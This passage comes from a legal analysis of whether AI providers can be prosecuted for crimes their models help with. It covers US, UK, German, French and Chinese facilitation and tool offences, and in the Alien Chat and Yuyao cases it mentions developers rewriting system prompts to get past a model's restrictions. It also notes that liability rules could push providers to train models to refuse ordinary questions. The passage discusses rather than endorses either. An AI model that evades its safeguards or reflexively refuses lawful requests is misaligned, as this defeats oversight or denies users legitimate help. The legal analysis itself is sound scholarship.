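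However, the provider has to prove that it acted reasonably, whereas a defendant normally gets the benefit of the doubt. If the evidence about the provider's safeguards were evenly balanced, the defence would fail. For a company with millions of users, the belief is so easy to prove that the trial would mostly be about its safeguards. The Act gives no guidance on what safeguards are good enough, so the company would find out only from the verdict. Prosecutors would probably leave responsible companies alone, but those companies would be relying on the prosecutors' restraint rather than on the law.

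The requirement of belief also works badly for rare and terrible crimes. Suppose the managers think that each of 10,000 suspicious users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing a dangerous virus. The chance that at least one will do it is about 9.5%, so the managers believe that it probably won't happen, and section 46 does not apply. Managers who expect a handful of petty frauds do hold the required belief, so they need the defence in section 50. In applying it, the court must consider how serious the anticipated crime is, but only once the prosecutor has proved that the defendant anticipated it. The defence therefore cannot make the first managers liable for accepting a 9.5% risk of an epidemic.

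## Standalone facilitation offences

A legislature can make it an offence to give a particular kind of help or supply a particular kind of tool, instead of writing one general rule for everyone who helps with a crime. Whether such a law applies without a downstream crime depends on its wording, and its title can be misleading. In New York, prosecutors charging criminal facilitation must prove that the anticipated crime took place, even though the state's penal code groups the offence with attempt and conspiracy under "Anticipatory Offenses", as Justia's *Criminal Facilitation in the Second Degree* (2020) shows.

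### New York's criminal facilitation law

The New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree* sets out the basic version of the offence. It applies to a person who gives someone the means or opportunity to commit a crime, "believing it probable" that the recipient intends to commit one. The helper doesn't have to want the crime to happen, but the help must "in fact" aid the recipient in committing a felony.

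In an example from the Law Commission, a sports shop assistant sells a baseball bat to a customer who will probably attack someone with it. In New York, the assistant could be guilty of facilitation if the customer went on to commit a serious assault, but would have committed no offence if the customer only played baseball.

Article 115, reprinted in *New York State Law*, also makes it no defence that the person who received the help was not prosecuted or was acquitted. Facilitators face lower penalties than accessories. Facilitating most felonies is a misdemeanour, although facilitating one of the gravest, such as murder, is itself a felony.

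This law would help a prosecutor in cases A and B. An employee who reads a user's plan, thinks it is probably genuine and leaves the account open could be guilty without wanting the plan to succeed. The law would not help in cases C and E, because nobody can prove a felony in either.

### Helping with a known plan

A legislature that drops the requirement of a downstream crime has to require something else, such as the helper's knowledge or intention. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code makes it an offence to provide "material support or resources", knowing or intending that someone will use them "in preparation for, or in carrying out" a listed crime, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Providing material support to terrorists*. The list includes attacks with biological and chemical weapons. A prosecutor has to prove the supporter's knowledge or intention, but the attack can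 still be at the planning stage.

The offence covers services as well as goods. *Title 18, §2339A*, a plain-language guide to the statute, lists training and expert help alongside money, weapons and false papers. An AI provider's employee who learned that a user was preparing a biological attack, and knowingly let the model keep advising that user, might be guilty even if the police arrested the user before the attack. A manager who only suspected that some user might plan such an attack would not be guilty, because recklessness is not enough. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023) counts the law and a related statute among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism laws.

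Section 842(p) is narrower and deals directly with information. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* recounts that its passage extended over three two-year Congresses, partly because of worries about free speech. Under § 842(p)(2)(A), the teacher must intend that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. Under § 842(p)(2)(B), it is enough to know that the recipient intends to use it that way. Neither provision requires anyone to build or use a weapon.

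The knowledge version produced almost no cases for 26 years before the prosecution of Christopher Arthur, who sold manuals and training on defending a home against a tyrannical government. The FBI searched a customer's home and found 14 live pipe bombs that matched the manuals. It then sent an informant, who told Arthur that federal agents would be coming back to the informant's house and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to defend the house with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in *United States v. Arthur* (2025).

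Buckshot was working for the FBI and had no plan to kill anyone. Arthur could have argued that he could not know of an intention that didn't exist, but his appeal was about free speech and his sentence, so the court did not decide that point. Prosecutors still obtained a long sentence for help with a crime that was never going to happen.

The court also explained that the teacher must know about the plan at the time of the teaching. If someone sends a bomb-making book to ten people and one of them later writes back to say that he will use it in an attack, the sender has not broken the law. On this reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's weights and afterwards hears about a dangerous download is not liable under the knowledge version of the offence. A hosted model is different because every answer is a new act of distribution. If an employee learns of a bomb plot on Monday and lets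 the model answer the plotter's questions on Tuesday, a prosecutor could argue that the company distributed Tuesday's answers with the required knowledge.

### When the offence still requires purpose

Congress created a similar offence for websites in 2018. Section 2421A applies to anyone who owns, manages or operates an interactive computer service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any particular advertisement led to a sale of sex. The president signed the law five days after the government seized Backpage under older statutes.

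Prosecutors hardly used the new offence. By March 2021, nearly three years after it was created, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found only one case brought under it. The defendant owned CityXGuide, a site that had taken over some of Backpage's business, and he later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors told the auditors they had rarely used the offence because it was new and they had already succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges.

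The fault element may also explain why the new offence added so little. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023), a federal appeals court read "promote or facilitate" to mean roughly the same as aiding and abetting, so the operator must want the prostitution to take place, as an accessory must. Not having to prove the downstream crime helps a prosecutor little if that crime was easy to prove and the purpose was hard to prove. Both are usually hard to prove against AI providers, so a law modelled on § 2421A would remove only one of the two obstacles.

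Britain has taken the same approach to online child abuse. Section 77 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to run or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. According to the government's factsheet, a company will not be criminally responsible if offenders use its service without its knowledge or intention. Ministers had not brought the section into force by late August 2026.

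### Marketplaces for illegal trade

German prosecutors failed to convict CyberBunker's operators of aiding crimes because the operators did not know about specific ones. Section 127 of the German Criminal Code, which took effect in 2021, avoids that problem for marketplaces by punishing anyone who intentionally runs an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain unlawful acts. Conditional intent is enough, and the prosecutor does not have to tie the operator to any particular sale. One reason for the law was that a marketplace can run automatically without its operator ever learning who is selling what.

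An AI provider's service is at least as automatic, but it would rarely meet the rest of the definition. A trading platform lets people offer or exchange goods, services or content, whereas a chatbot mostly supplies its own answers. The platform must also have a criminal purpose, which a general-purpose model does not. A website where people trade stolen model accounts, or models altered to help with fraud, would fit the definition much better.

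In France, article 323-3-2 of the Criminal Code, as enacted in 2023, makes it an offence for the operator of an online platform to knowingly allow the transfer of products, content or services that are plainly illegal. The article covers platforms that admit only users who hide their identity, or that neglect certain legal duties. The prosecutor does not have to identify the buyers or sellers, or prove that the whole platform exists for crime.

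That makes the offence easier to use against a service with many lawful customers. In August 2024, French judges placed Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, under formal investigation. The suspected offences included complicity in running a platform that enabled illegal transactions by an organised group. Durov denied wrongdoing, and a formal investigation is not a conviction. Most of Telegram's users are not criminals, so prosecutors evidently thought the offence could apply beyond drug markets. They would find it harder to apply to a chatbot, unless users could trade through it.

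### Tools made for crime

A legislature can instead criminalise making or supplying the tool. Section 7 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 punishes a person who makes or supplies an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used that way. The official notes give the example of a device that makes an electricity meter run incorrectly. Supplying the device can be an offence even if nobody has used it to cheat the electricity company. "Article" includes computer programs and data, so a model, or a set of prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, could qualify.

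Tejay Fletcher ran iSpoof, a website whose subscribers could make a phone call appear to come from the victim's bank. He pleaded guilty to charges that included supplying an article for use in fraud, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Extensive fraud had occurred, with estimated losses of over £100 million, but a section 7 charge allows a prosecutor to concentrate on what the website was for, without linking its supplier to each loss.

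Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies a broader test to hacking tools. It is an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for hacking. A supplier is also guilty if they believe that the article "is likely to be used" for hacking, even if they designed it for something else. Adam Mudd pleaded guilty under this section after creating Titanium Stresser, a service that flooded computers with traffic until they stopped working. Customers used it for about 1.7 million attacks.

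A test of likely use is difficult to apply because security professionals and criminals use many of the same programs, such as network scanners that find open connections. Under guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, prosecutors should consider whether someone developed the program primarily and deliberately for crime, whether it is on general sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. All three factors would favour the provider of a general-purpose AI model that helps programmers test their own systems.

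However, those questions are in the guidance, not in the Act. Like section 46 of the Serious Crime Act, section 3A, read literally, could cover almost any provider that expects some misuse, so the company would be relying on prosecutors' restraint. The company would be worse off than under section 46 in one way, because section 3A has no defence of acting reasonably.

### AI image generators

Parliament wrote two tool offences with AI in mind. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, adds both to the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

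The new section 46A concerns models that generate child sexual abuse images. Under it, a person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing for creating such images, or by possessing or supplying a thing made or adapted for that purpose. The prosecutor does not need to show that anyone has generated an image with it. The maximum sentence is five years. A supplier has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. Like section 77, this offence needs ministerial regulations before it takes effect, and the official text still showed it as not in force on 25 August 2026.

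Making and possessing the images was already illegal, so the gap in the law concerned the models, which offenders produce by further training an ordinary image generator on abuse images or on pictures of one child. The government's factsheet describes an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims, and states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A factsheet can't bind a court, but this statement matches the wording of the offence. An ordinary developer has not made its model "for use for" creating abuse images, even if an offender later adapts it. The person who adapts the model commits the offence, as does anyone who knowingly passes it on. That could include a website that hosts other people's models and leaves one up after learning what it does.

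Section 66I, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools for making fake intimate images, including apps that undress people in photographs. It goes further than the other offences because it doesn't depend on the supplier's state of mind. A company supplies a tool for this use if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that it does. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any employee wanted such images or that anyone made one. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. Directors and similar officers are also guilty if they consented to the company's offence or deliberately ignored it.

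This removes several problems that arise in cases against users. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, reliance on platforms for data, and national borders can all hinder prosecutions over images made with Grok. A prosecutor who charges the supplier doesn't need to identify the user. Borders remain a problem, though, because the Act extends the offence to what UK companies do abroad but not to what foreign companies do abroad. A prosecutor charging an American provider would probably have to show that it supplied the tool in England or Wales.

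The supplier of an app called something like "Undress Anyone" would be easy to convict under section 66I. A general-purpose chatbot that also edits photographs is a harder case, because a reasonable person would consider that the company supplies it for many other purposes. But the Act does not require the images to be the tool's only purpose, and a prosecutor could focus on the editing feature, especially if the company had advertised it with revealing pictures. The case would then depend on the defence of having taken "all reasonable steps", which sounds more demanding than acting reasonably, the standard in section 50 of the Serious Crime Act. A company that adopted nine sensible safeguards but neglected a tenth might have acted reasonably overall without taking every reasonable step. The Home Office issued guidance for police on the offence in October 2026, in *Making or supplying purported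 intimate image generators*, but until courts have decided some cases, providers can only guess which steps count.

### Why a general-purpose model is a poor fit

A meter-tampering device has hardly any honest uses. Once a prosecutor proves what it was designed for, evidence of a completed fraud would add almost nothing to the proof that supplying it was wrong. The same is true of a model built for crime. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malicious software and fraudulent emails, as an alternative to ChatGPT without the ethical limits. A jury would understand what that product was for without evidence that it had harmed anyone.

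The design of a general-purpose model is much weaker evidence of a link to crime than the design of a specialised tool. The same training lets the model explain how a poison acts on the body, whether the user is a nurse or a murderer. Legislatures therefore have to define the link some other way, and most of their definitions either exclude general-purpose providers or cover nearly all of them.

| Offence | What links the help to crime | Would it apply to a general-purpose provider? |
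|---|---|---|
| §§ 2339A and 842(p)(2)(B) | Knowledge of a plan, or of the recipient's intention | Only after someone at the company learns of it |
| §§ 842(p)(2)(A) and 2421A; UK section 77 | The defendant's intention | Only if the company wants the crime |
| German section 127 | The platform's criminal purpose | Almost never |
| French article 323-3-2 | Knowingly allowing illegal trade | Perhaps, if users trade through the service |
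| UK Fraud Act, section 7 | Design for fraud, or intention | Almost never |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intention, or belief in likely use | Literally yes, but prosecutors would hold back |
| UK section 46A | A tool made or adapted for abuse images | Not the original developer |
| UK section 66I | How a reasonable person would see the tool | Possibly, for an image feature without good safeguards |

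A developer can also fall outside a design test while contributing more to the crime than the person who falls within it. Suppose an offender spends an afternoon adapting a downloaded model to write extortion letters. The offender has made a tool for crime, but nearly all its abilities come from the developer's original training. It is fair to blame the offender more, since only the offender chose the criminal use. But if the developer knew the model could be adapted in an afternoon, it may have created a much larger danger, and none of the design offences would cover its conduct.

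### The free-speech objection

A chatbot facilitates crime mostly with words, and in the United States a law that punishes words must comply with the First Amendment. The best-known case concerns *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press. A man hired James Perry to kill his ex-wife and disabled son. In 1993 Perry murdered them and the boy's nurse, following many of the book's instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders.

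In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the suit proceed, holding that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from liability for aiding and abetting. The publisher later settled. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it knew criminals would use the book to plan murders for hire and intended them to. The court noted that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability based only on foreseeing misuse or knowing it could happen. An AI provider would not make Paladin's concession, so *Rice* is a weak precedent against one.

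The same court went further in *Arthur*, holding by two votes to one that knowledge of a recipient's violent plan is enough for a conviction under § 842(p)(2)(B). The majority treated teaching bomb-making to such a person as speech integral to criminal conduct, which the First Amendment does not protect. It reasoned that the pupil would lack the means to commit the crime without the lesson. That is doubtful as a general claim, because the Justice Department had told Congress before it passed the law that bomb-making manuals were readily available, according to the Congressional Research Service. The majority's comparison with supplying explosives is more persuasive, since a person who gives a bomb to a known killer is not excused because the killer could have got one from someone else.

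Judge Roger Gregory, dissenting, objected that the statute makes a speaker's guilt depend on the listener's intention, which the speaker can only guess. He imagined a physics professor who gives a lecture on combustion after receiving a threatening letter from someone who may attend. A cautious professor might cancel, and everyone else would miss the lecture. The Fourth Circuit majority replied that the professor would lack the knowledge the statute requires.

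Gregory's worry is more serious for a provider with millions of users than for a professor. A company can't question everyone who asks about fertiliser, and it could respond to the risk of prosecution by training its model to refuse them all. It also has more reason to be overcautious, because it loses less by refusing a farmer's question than a professor loses by cancelling a lecture. A rule based on likely use would encourage such refusals, while a rule that requires actual knowledge of a particular plan would limit them, since the company would have no reason to refuse users it knows nothing about.

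Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, proposed a different way to decide which speech can be punished in "Crime-Facilitating Speech" (2005). Much of the information that helps criminals also helps other people, such as a chemistry textbook or a newspaper report on how burglars defeated an alarm. Volokh argued against making protection depend on whether the author meant well, because a malicious author's book can be just as informative to honest readers and juries are bad at judging intent. He would allow punishment in three situations: when the speaker tells only a few people and knows they are likely criminals, when the information has virtually no lawful use, and when it could help cause an extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

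A chatbot's answer doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It goes to one listener, like a private conversation, but the company usually knows no more about that listener than a publisher knows about a reader. If an employee has read the user's plan, the answer is more like a private conversation, and Volokh's exception for known criminals would apply. If nobody has read it, the provider is more like a publisher and would be protected for most subjects, though not for instructions useful only to thieves or for serious help with a biological weapon. That result seems about right and is close to what §§ 2339A and 842(p)(2)(B) already require for known plans.

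All this assumes that a model's output counts as speech. In "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects it, largely because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replies in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024) that developers don't choose a model's specific outputs and so aren't expressing anything through them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but that ruling did not settle the question.

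Salib is right that it is strange to treat an answer nobody at the company has seen as the company's self-expression, but users may still have an interest in receiving it. If a state banned models from explaining how to obtain a lawful abortion, the ban would mainly harm the people who wanted that information. Where a law requires knowledge of a specific violent plan, it may not matter much whether AI answers are speech, since *Arthur* upheld such a law for human speech. The question would matter more if an American state copied section 66I's reasonable-person test and applied it to instructions. The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that even a prosecution for threats requires at least recklessness, so a law against dangerous answers would probably need some fault element if those answers are speech.

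### The five cases under standalone offences

In case A, the prosecutor needs an offence that covers this kind of help, and there may not be one. Neither the user's conviction nor the log is enough on its own. If the user built a bomb and an employee had read the plan, § 842(p)(2)(B) could apply. If the user defrauded a widow, section 7 of the Fraud Act would not apply, because the model isn't designed for fraud and nobody intended it to be used that way. Case B is the same, except that the user's intention may be harder to prove when nobody knows who the user is.

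These offences have the greatest advantage over accessory liability in Case D. Even if the police arrest the user when he has only written a shopping list, an employee who knowingly allowed the model to teach him about explosives has committed an offence. Arthur's own case was similar, with an informant in place of the user. However, the employee must know about the plan, so these offences don't help the prosecutor if no human read the exchange.

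In case C the managers know that about ten of 10,000 suspicious users will probably offend. Section 842(p)(2)(B) refers to knowing what "such person" intends, which the Fourth Circuit took to mean a specified recipient, and the managers don't know what any particular user intends. Section 2339A does not contain those words, so a prosecutor could argue that managers who expect ten terrorist attacks know that their service will be used for terrorism. A court would more likely ask what they knew about the support they gave to each user, and they knew only that each had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of offending. If the suspected crimes were hacking, section 3A would be the prosecutor's best option, because the managers believed that somebody was likely to use the model for it. The CPS guidance would help the provider, but less so if the managers had a list of suspicious accounts and did nothing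 about it.

Most of these offences fail in case E. The testers were not criminals, so there was no criminal plan for the managers to know about, and weak safeguards don't mean that a model was designed for crime. Section 66I is the exception. Suppose the testers easily obtained fake nude images of real people, and the managers released the image editor without fixing it. The prosecutor could win without finding any user who had made such an image, if the jury thought that a reasonable person would regard the editor as a tool for making them. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, which the managers' test results would make very hard.

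## China's offence of assisting online crime

Since 2015, China has had a general offence of helping other people commit crimes online, and prosecutors have charged tens of thousands of people a year with it. Under Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law, the helper is guilty of a separate crime with its own penalty, rather than being an accomplice to the principal's crime. No other country has tried this on such a scale. But the offence is only partly separate from the principal's crime, because prosecutors usually have to show that the person helped did something criminal.

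### What the prosecutor must prove

A person commits the offence by helping others while knowing that they are using information networks to commit crimes, if the circumstances are serious. The help can be technical support, such as internet access, server hosting or data storage, or other help such as advertising or payment processing. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A company can also commit the offence, in which case the court fines it and punishes the individuals responsible. If the same conduct also amounts to a graver crime, such as being an accomplice to a large fraud, the court convicts the helper of that crime instead.

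These terms are vague, and prosecutors rarely used the offence until the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecuting body, explained them in their *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2019). The Interpretation took effect on 1 November 2019.

Article 11 of the interpretation lists situations in which a court may find that the helper knew about the crime, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Most of these situations have an obvious equivalent for AI providers, though the article was not written for them.

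| Situation in Article 11 | Possible equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Carrying on after a regulator has given notice | Keeping an account open after an official warning about it |
| Failing to carry out legal management duties after receiving a report | Ignoring a victim's report that a user is running a scam |
| Clearly abnormal prices or ways of trading | Charging ten times the usual price for a model without safeguards |
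| Supplying tools or help made specially for illegal activity | Selling a model trained to write scam messages |
| Frequently hiding connections, destroying data or using false identities to avoid supervision | Deleting logs to keep them from investigators |
| Helping others to avoid supervision or investigation | Teaching users to defeat a bank's fraud checks |
| Other circumstances that are enough to show knowledge | Left to the court |

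Article 11 helps the prosecutor more if it creates a presumption than if it only permits an inference. If a regulator's notice created a presumption, the court would have to find knowledge unless the defendant disproved it. If the notice only supported an inference, the defendant would just have to raise a reasonable doubt. In *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视*, a study of how Chinese courts find knowledge, Xie (2026) argues that Article 11 only permits an inference, because under its wording a court "may" find knowledge but does not have to. However, the officials who drafted the interpretation called the rule a presumption, and many courts have followed them.

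### When nobody can verify the helped crime

Under Article 13, a helper can be convicted if investigators can confirm the principal's criminal act, even if the principal has not been caught, has not been tried, or is too young to be punished. This covers case B, where the crime is certain but the user is unknown.

Under Article 12, circumstances are serious if the defendant helped three or more recipients, processed payments of at least 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), provided at least 50,000 yuan through advertising and similar means, or made at least 10,000 yuan in illegal gains. They are also serious if the helped crime had serious consequences or the defendant had recently received an administrative penalty for similar conduct.

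The second paragraph of Article 12 comes closest to removing the need to prove a downstream crime. It applies when objective conditions make it impossible to verify whether the assisted conduct "reached the degree of a crime". The helper is still guilty if the relevant amount is at least five times the ordinary threshold, or if the consequences were especially serious. The thresholds rise to 1 million yuan for payments, 250,000 yuan for advertising funds and 50,000 yuan for illegal gains, and helping three recipients is no longer enough.

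Suppose a payment company knowingly processes 600,000 yuan for the operators of a fake investment site and keeps a 3% fee, or 18,000 yuan. If the police find enough victims to confirm a criminal fraud, the company is guilty, since both figures exceed the ordinary thresholds. If the police can't verify that the operators' conduct was serious enough to be a crime, the company is not guilty, because both figures are below the higher thresholds that then apply: 1 million yuan processed or 50,000 yuan earned. If it had processed 1.2 million yuan, it would be guilty in either case.

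The phrase about degree matters because Chinese law often distinguishes crimes from lesser violations by amount. Online fraud generally becomes a crime at 3,000 yuan. A gang might take 100 yuan from each of thousands of people, most of whom never report it, so the police may be unable to prove that any one swindler reached 3,000. But the company that processed all the payments has a record of the total. *网络共犯中的罪量要素适用困境与教义学应对* (Yan, 2020) defends separate thresholds for helpers and principals, arguing that online offences build up from many small acts.

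On a narrow reading, the prosecutor must still prove that the recipients were defrauding people, but not how much they took. On a broad reading, a large enough sum is sufficient even if nobody knows what the recipients did. The narrow reading fits the wording better. It also fits Deng's argument in *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化* that courts should verify that the downstream conduct was unlawful before convicting under Article 287-2. Deng's review of published first-instance judgments found no clear standard in practice, and Yu and Chen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, still list the unclear boundary of "crime" among the offence's main problems.

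### The campaign against card sellers

The offence was rarely used until 10 October 2020, when the government launched a campaign to cut off the supply of bank and phone cards to fraudsters. Xie counted the published judgments for each year.

| Year | Published judgments |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 |
| 2016 | 13 |
| 2017 | 46 |
| 2018 | 76 |
| 2019 | 194 |
| 2020 | 3,402 |
| 2021 | 23,522 |
| 2022 | 12,551 |
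| 2023 | 17,110 |
| 2024 | 13,069 |

Of the 2020 judgments, 2,661 came after the campaign began. The later figures are too low because courts have published fewer judgments since mid-2023. Prosecutors charged about 129,000 people with the offence in 2021. The Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) reported 31,622 prosecutions for 2025, down 61.7%, which implies about 82,600 in 2024. *Chinese courts intensify crackdown on cyber crimes* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts concluded 25,000 such cases in 2025, down 62%, and punished 38,000 people.

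Many of the defendants were people who had sold or lent a bank card, rather than technology companies or professional criminals. In one of Xie's examples, a man named Xiong sold a bank card and phone card together for 500 yuan, and about 500,000 yuan from frauds passed through the account. The court found that he knew enough to be guilty because he had signed the bank's standard warning against selling accounts, and it sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Another defendant, Chen, lent a card to a cousin's husband without payment. The court avoided the question of what Chen knew, pointed to the 221,695 yuan that seven fraud victims had paid into the account, and imposed three months' detention.

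Xie calls this reasoning backwards. The arrival of stolen money proves that someone used the card for fraud, but it isn't evidence of what the cardholder knew beforehand. Xie searched 18,504 judgments and found 146 in which the defendant's knowledge was really in dispute. In 98 of them, the court stretched Article 11 to situations it does not list, such as having watched an anti-fraud video. Xie selected these cases because they were contested, so they don't show how often courts make this mistake overall. Xie also reports, from fieldwork, that local police had quotas for these cases, which would explain some of the pressure to convict.

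In most of these examples, the downstream fraud was clear because victims had reported it and bank records showed their money arriving. The courts went wrong mainly in judging what the helper knew. The campaign is therefore better evidence of the danger of convicting on weak proof of fault than of convicting without a downstream crime. One exception is the case of a woman named Zhu, who gave several bank cards to her husband. He said she did not know what he was doing with them, and her lawyer argued that the payments into the cards did not match the frauds in the charges. The court convicted her anyway and fined her 10,000 yuan.

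### The critics and the defenders

In *Overcriminalization in Cybercrime Governance*, Li (2026) argues that courts have expanded the offence by presuming knowledge too readily and applying the numerical thresholds mechanically. Li uses three cases from the official court database to argue that judges have not clearly distinguished neutral technical services from culpable help.

Li proposes four limits on the offence. Courts should require actual knowledge. They should convict the supplier of a neutral service only if the service created a risk that the law does not permit and that risk led to the harm. Where the upstream crime can be identified, they should treat the helper as an ordinary accomplice. They should also fit sentences more closely to the individual.

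The third proposal would largely confine Article 287-2 to cases where the principal's crime is hard to establish. A card seller might be worse off under it if prosecutors could prove he was an accomplice, because an accomplice to a large fraud can face a much longer sentence than three years. The proposal would help defendants like Chen only if courts also required proof of what those defendants knew.

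The case for the offence is that online crime can be divided among suppliers who are hard to prosecute as accessories. In a fraud, one group may steal data, another host websites and a third move money, and none needs to know the others' plans. The University of Oxford's *New paper reveals industrialisation of cybercrime in China* describes research on 282,000 cybercrime cases that Chinese courts decided between 2017 and 2021. Almost 40% involved fraud charges and another 23% charges of assisting cybercrime. The division of labour is real, though these figures partly reflect whom the police chose to pursue.

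Xiao and Zhang argue in *Analysis of the Recognition of “Clearly Knowing”* (2024) that requiring precise knowledge would defeat the purpose of the offence, which is to cut off the businesses that supply online criminals. They would convict people who should have known about the crime, but not those who merely might have known. In one example, a group unblocked WeChat accounts for money after WeChat had warned that the accounts might be involved in fraud, and they think the court was right to find knowledge. In another, a bank's automatic system froze a man's cards for three days without explanation, which they would not treat as notice of a crime.

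The distinction is sensible, but "should have known" is a negligence standard, and the statute requires knowledge. Their data also suggest that doubts about knowledge seldom led prosecutors to drop a case. Of 1,029 decisions not to prosecute in 2022 and 2023, only nine explicitly relied on a lack of knowledge. Most were made because the offence was minor.

The authorities have since narrowed their approach. Guidance in 2024 encouraged administrative penalties instead of prosecution for some minors, students and people who had been tricked or forced into helping. In July 2025 the court, the procuratorate and the police ministry issued 16 articles that aim to prevent convictions "based solely on objective facts" (Lexis China, *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes*, 2025). The articles also revised the thresholds for card cases. They remain severe towards organisers,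 including those who recruit students or elderly people to supply cards (China Daily, *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers*, 2025).

The July guidance can't explain all of the fall in prosecutions that year, because prosecutors must already have been cutting back. If they had kept to their 2024 pace until the end of July and then stopped completely, the fall would have been about 42%, not 61.7%.

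### Would it reach an AI provider?

The offence covers technical support and applies to companies, so an AI provider could in principle commit it. But the crime the provider assists must use an information network. That includes fraud through a messaging app, though probably not a poisoning by someone who asked a chatbot about poisons.

Chinese scholars disagree about how far the offence should extend. Shi, in *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes*, reports the view that supplying a general-purpose AI tool is neutral conduct, because the provider cannot foresee the particular crimes users will commit. Shi worries that treating every provider as an accessory would hold back the technology, but would place the main criminal liability on a developer that knows its technology may be used illegally and installs no safeguards against such use. Every large provider knows that some users will misuse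 its model, so this standard is too broad unless liability depends mainly on the absence of safeguards.

According to *People using AI tech to aid cybercrime will face severe penalties* (Cao, 2025), the July 2025 guidance calls for severe punishment of people who use AI techniques such as deep synthesis, which includes deepfakes, to assist cybercrime. This description fits someone who makes fake videos for a fraud gang better than it fits the company whose model produced them.

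For an online fraud in case A or B, the prosecutor would need evidence that someone at the provider knew about it, and Article 11 makes knowledge easier to establish than it is under American law. A company that received a victim's detailed report and did nothing would risk conviction. An automated flag that nobody had examined should count for less, by analogy with the frozen bank cards. In case D, the provider may already have helped with a crime, because Chinese law generally punishes preparation. A prosecution in case E would fail because the provider has not yet helped any criminal.

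Case C depends on how courts read Article 12. Suppose the 10,000 suspicious users each pay 200 yuan a month, and ten of them go on to commit online fraud. Those ten pay the provider 24,000 yuan a year, which is above the ordinary threshold for illegal gains but below the higher one. On the narrow reading, courts can't count the fees from all 10,000 users, because most of them never defraud anyone, and the prosecutor can't identify the ten who do. On the broad reading, all the fees count, and the provider would pass the higher threshold on the first day. That threshold is meant to compensate for missing proof, but it would be no obstacle to prosecuting a large company.

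### Prosecuting the output instead

The best-known Chinese prosecution of AI developers, over the companion app Alien Chat, did not end in a conviction under Article 287-2. Users of the app held sexual conversations with AI characters. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports the trial court's finding that the developers connected the app to an overseas language model and rewrote its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, to get past its restrictions. The court also found that they took more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

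In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of an AI chatbot app of making obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. Examiners took a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

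The defendants appealed, and the higher court adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to consider calling technical experts. On 3 December 2026 it changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material for profit but left the sentences unchanged. Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, describes the authorities' uncertainty about the charge. The police had opened the case as illegal use of an information network, and the prosecutors had charged only dissemination.

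An assistance charge would have been awkward because the users were probably not committing a crime. The offence of making obscene material requires a profit motive, and they were chatting privately for their own amusement. The courts treated the developers as the makers, so they did not need to show that anyone else had committed a crime. The illegal material was also in the company's own records, as it is with abuse images made on a hosted model.

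A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, explained this approach more fully in a similar case. Six people had bypassed a model's safeguards and sold a service that generated more than 370,000 still images, many of them obscene. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument because users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and the defendants had real control over the output. Their prison sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

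The trial judge in Yuyao also said that an ordinary generative model with content filters is not a criminal tool. The defendants were guilty because they had deliberately turned one into a tool for producing obscene material. That reasoning does not apply to a provider when a user defeats its safeguards. It also would not cover most downstream crimes, because a persuasive letter to a widow or an explanation of how a poison works is usually legal to write and becomes part of a crime only when someone uses it to commit one.

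## Endangerment offences: punishing the danger itself

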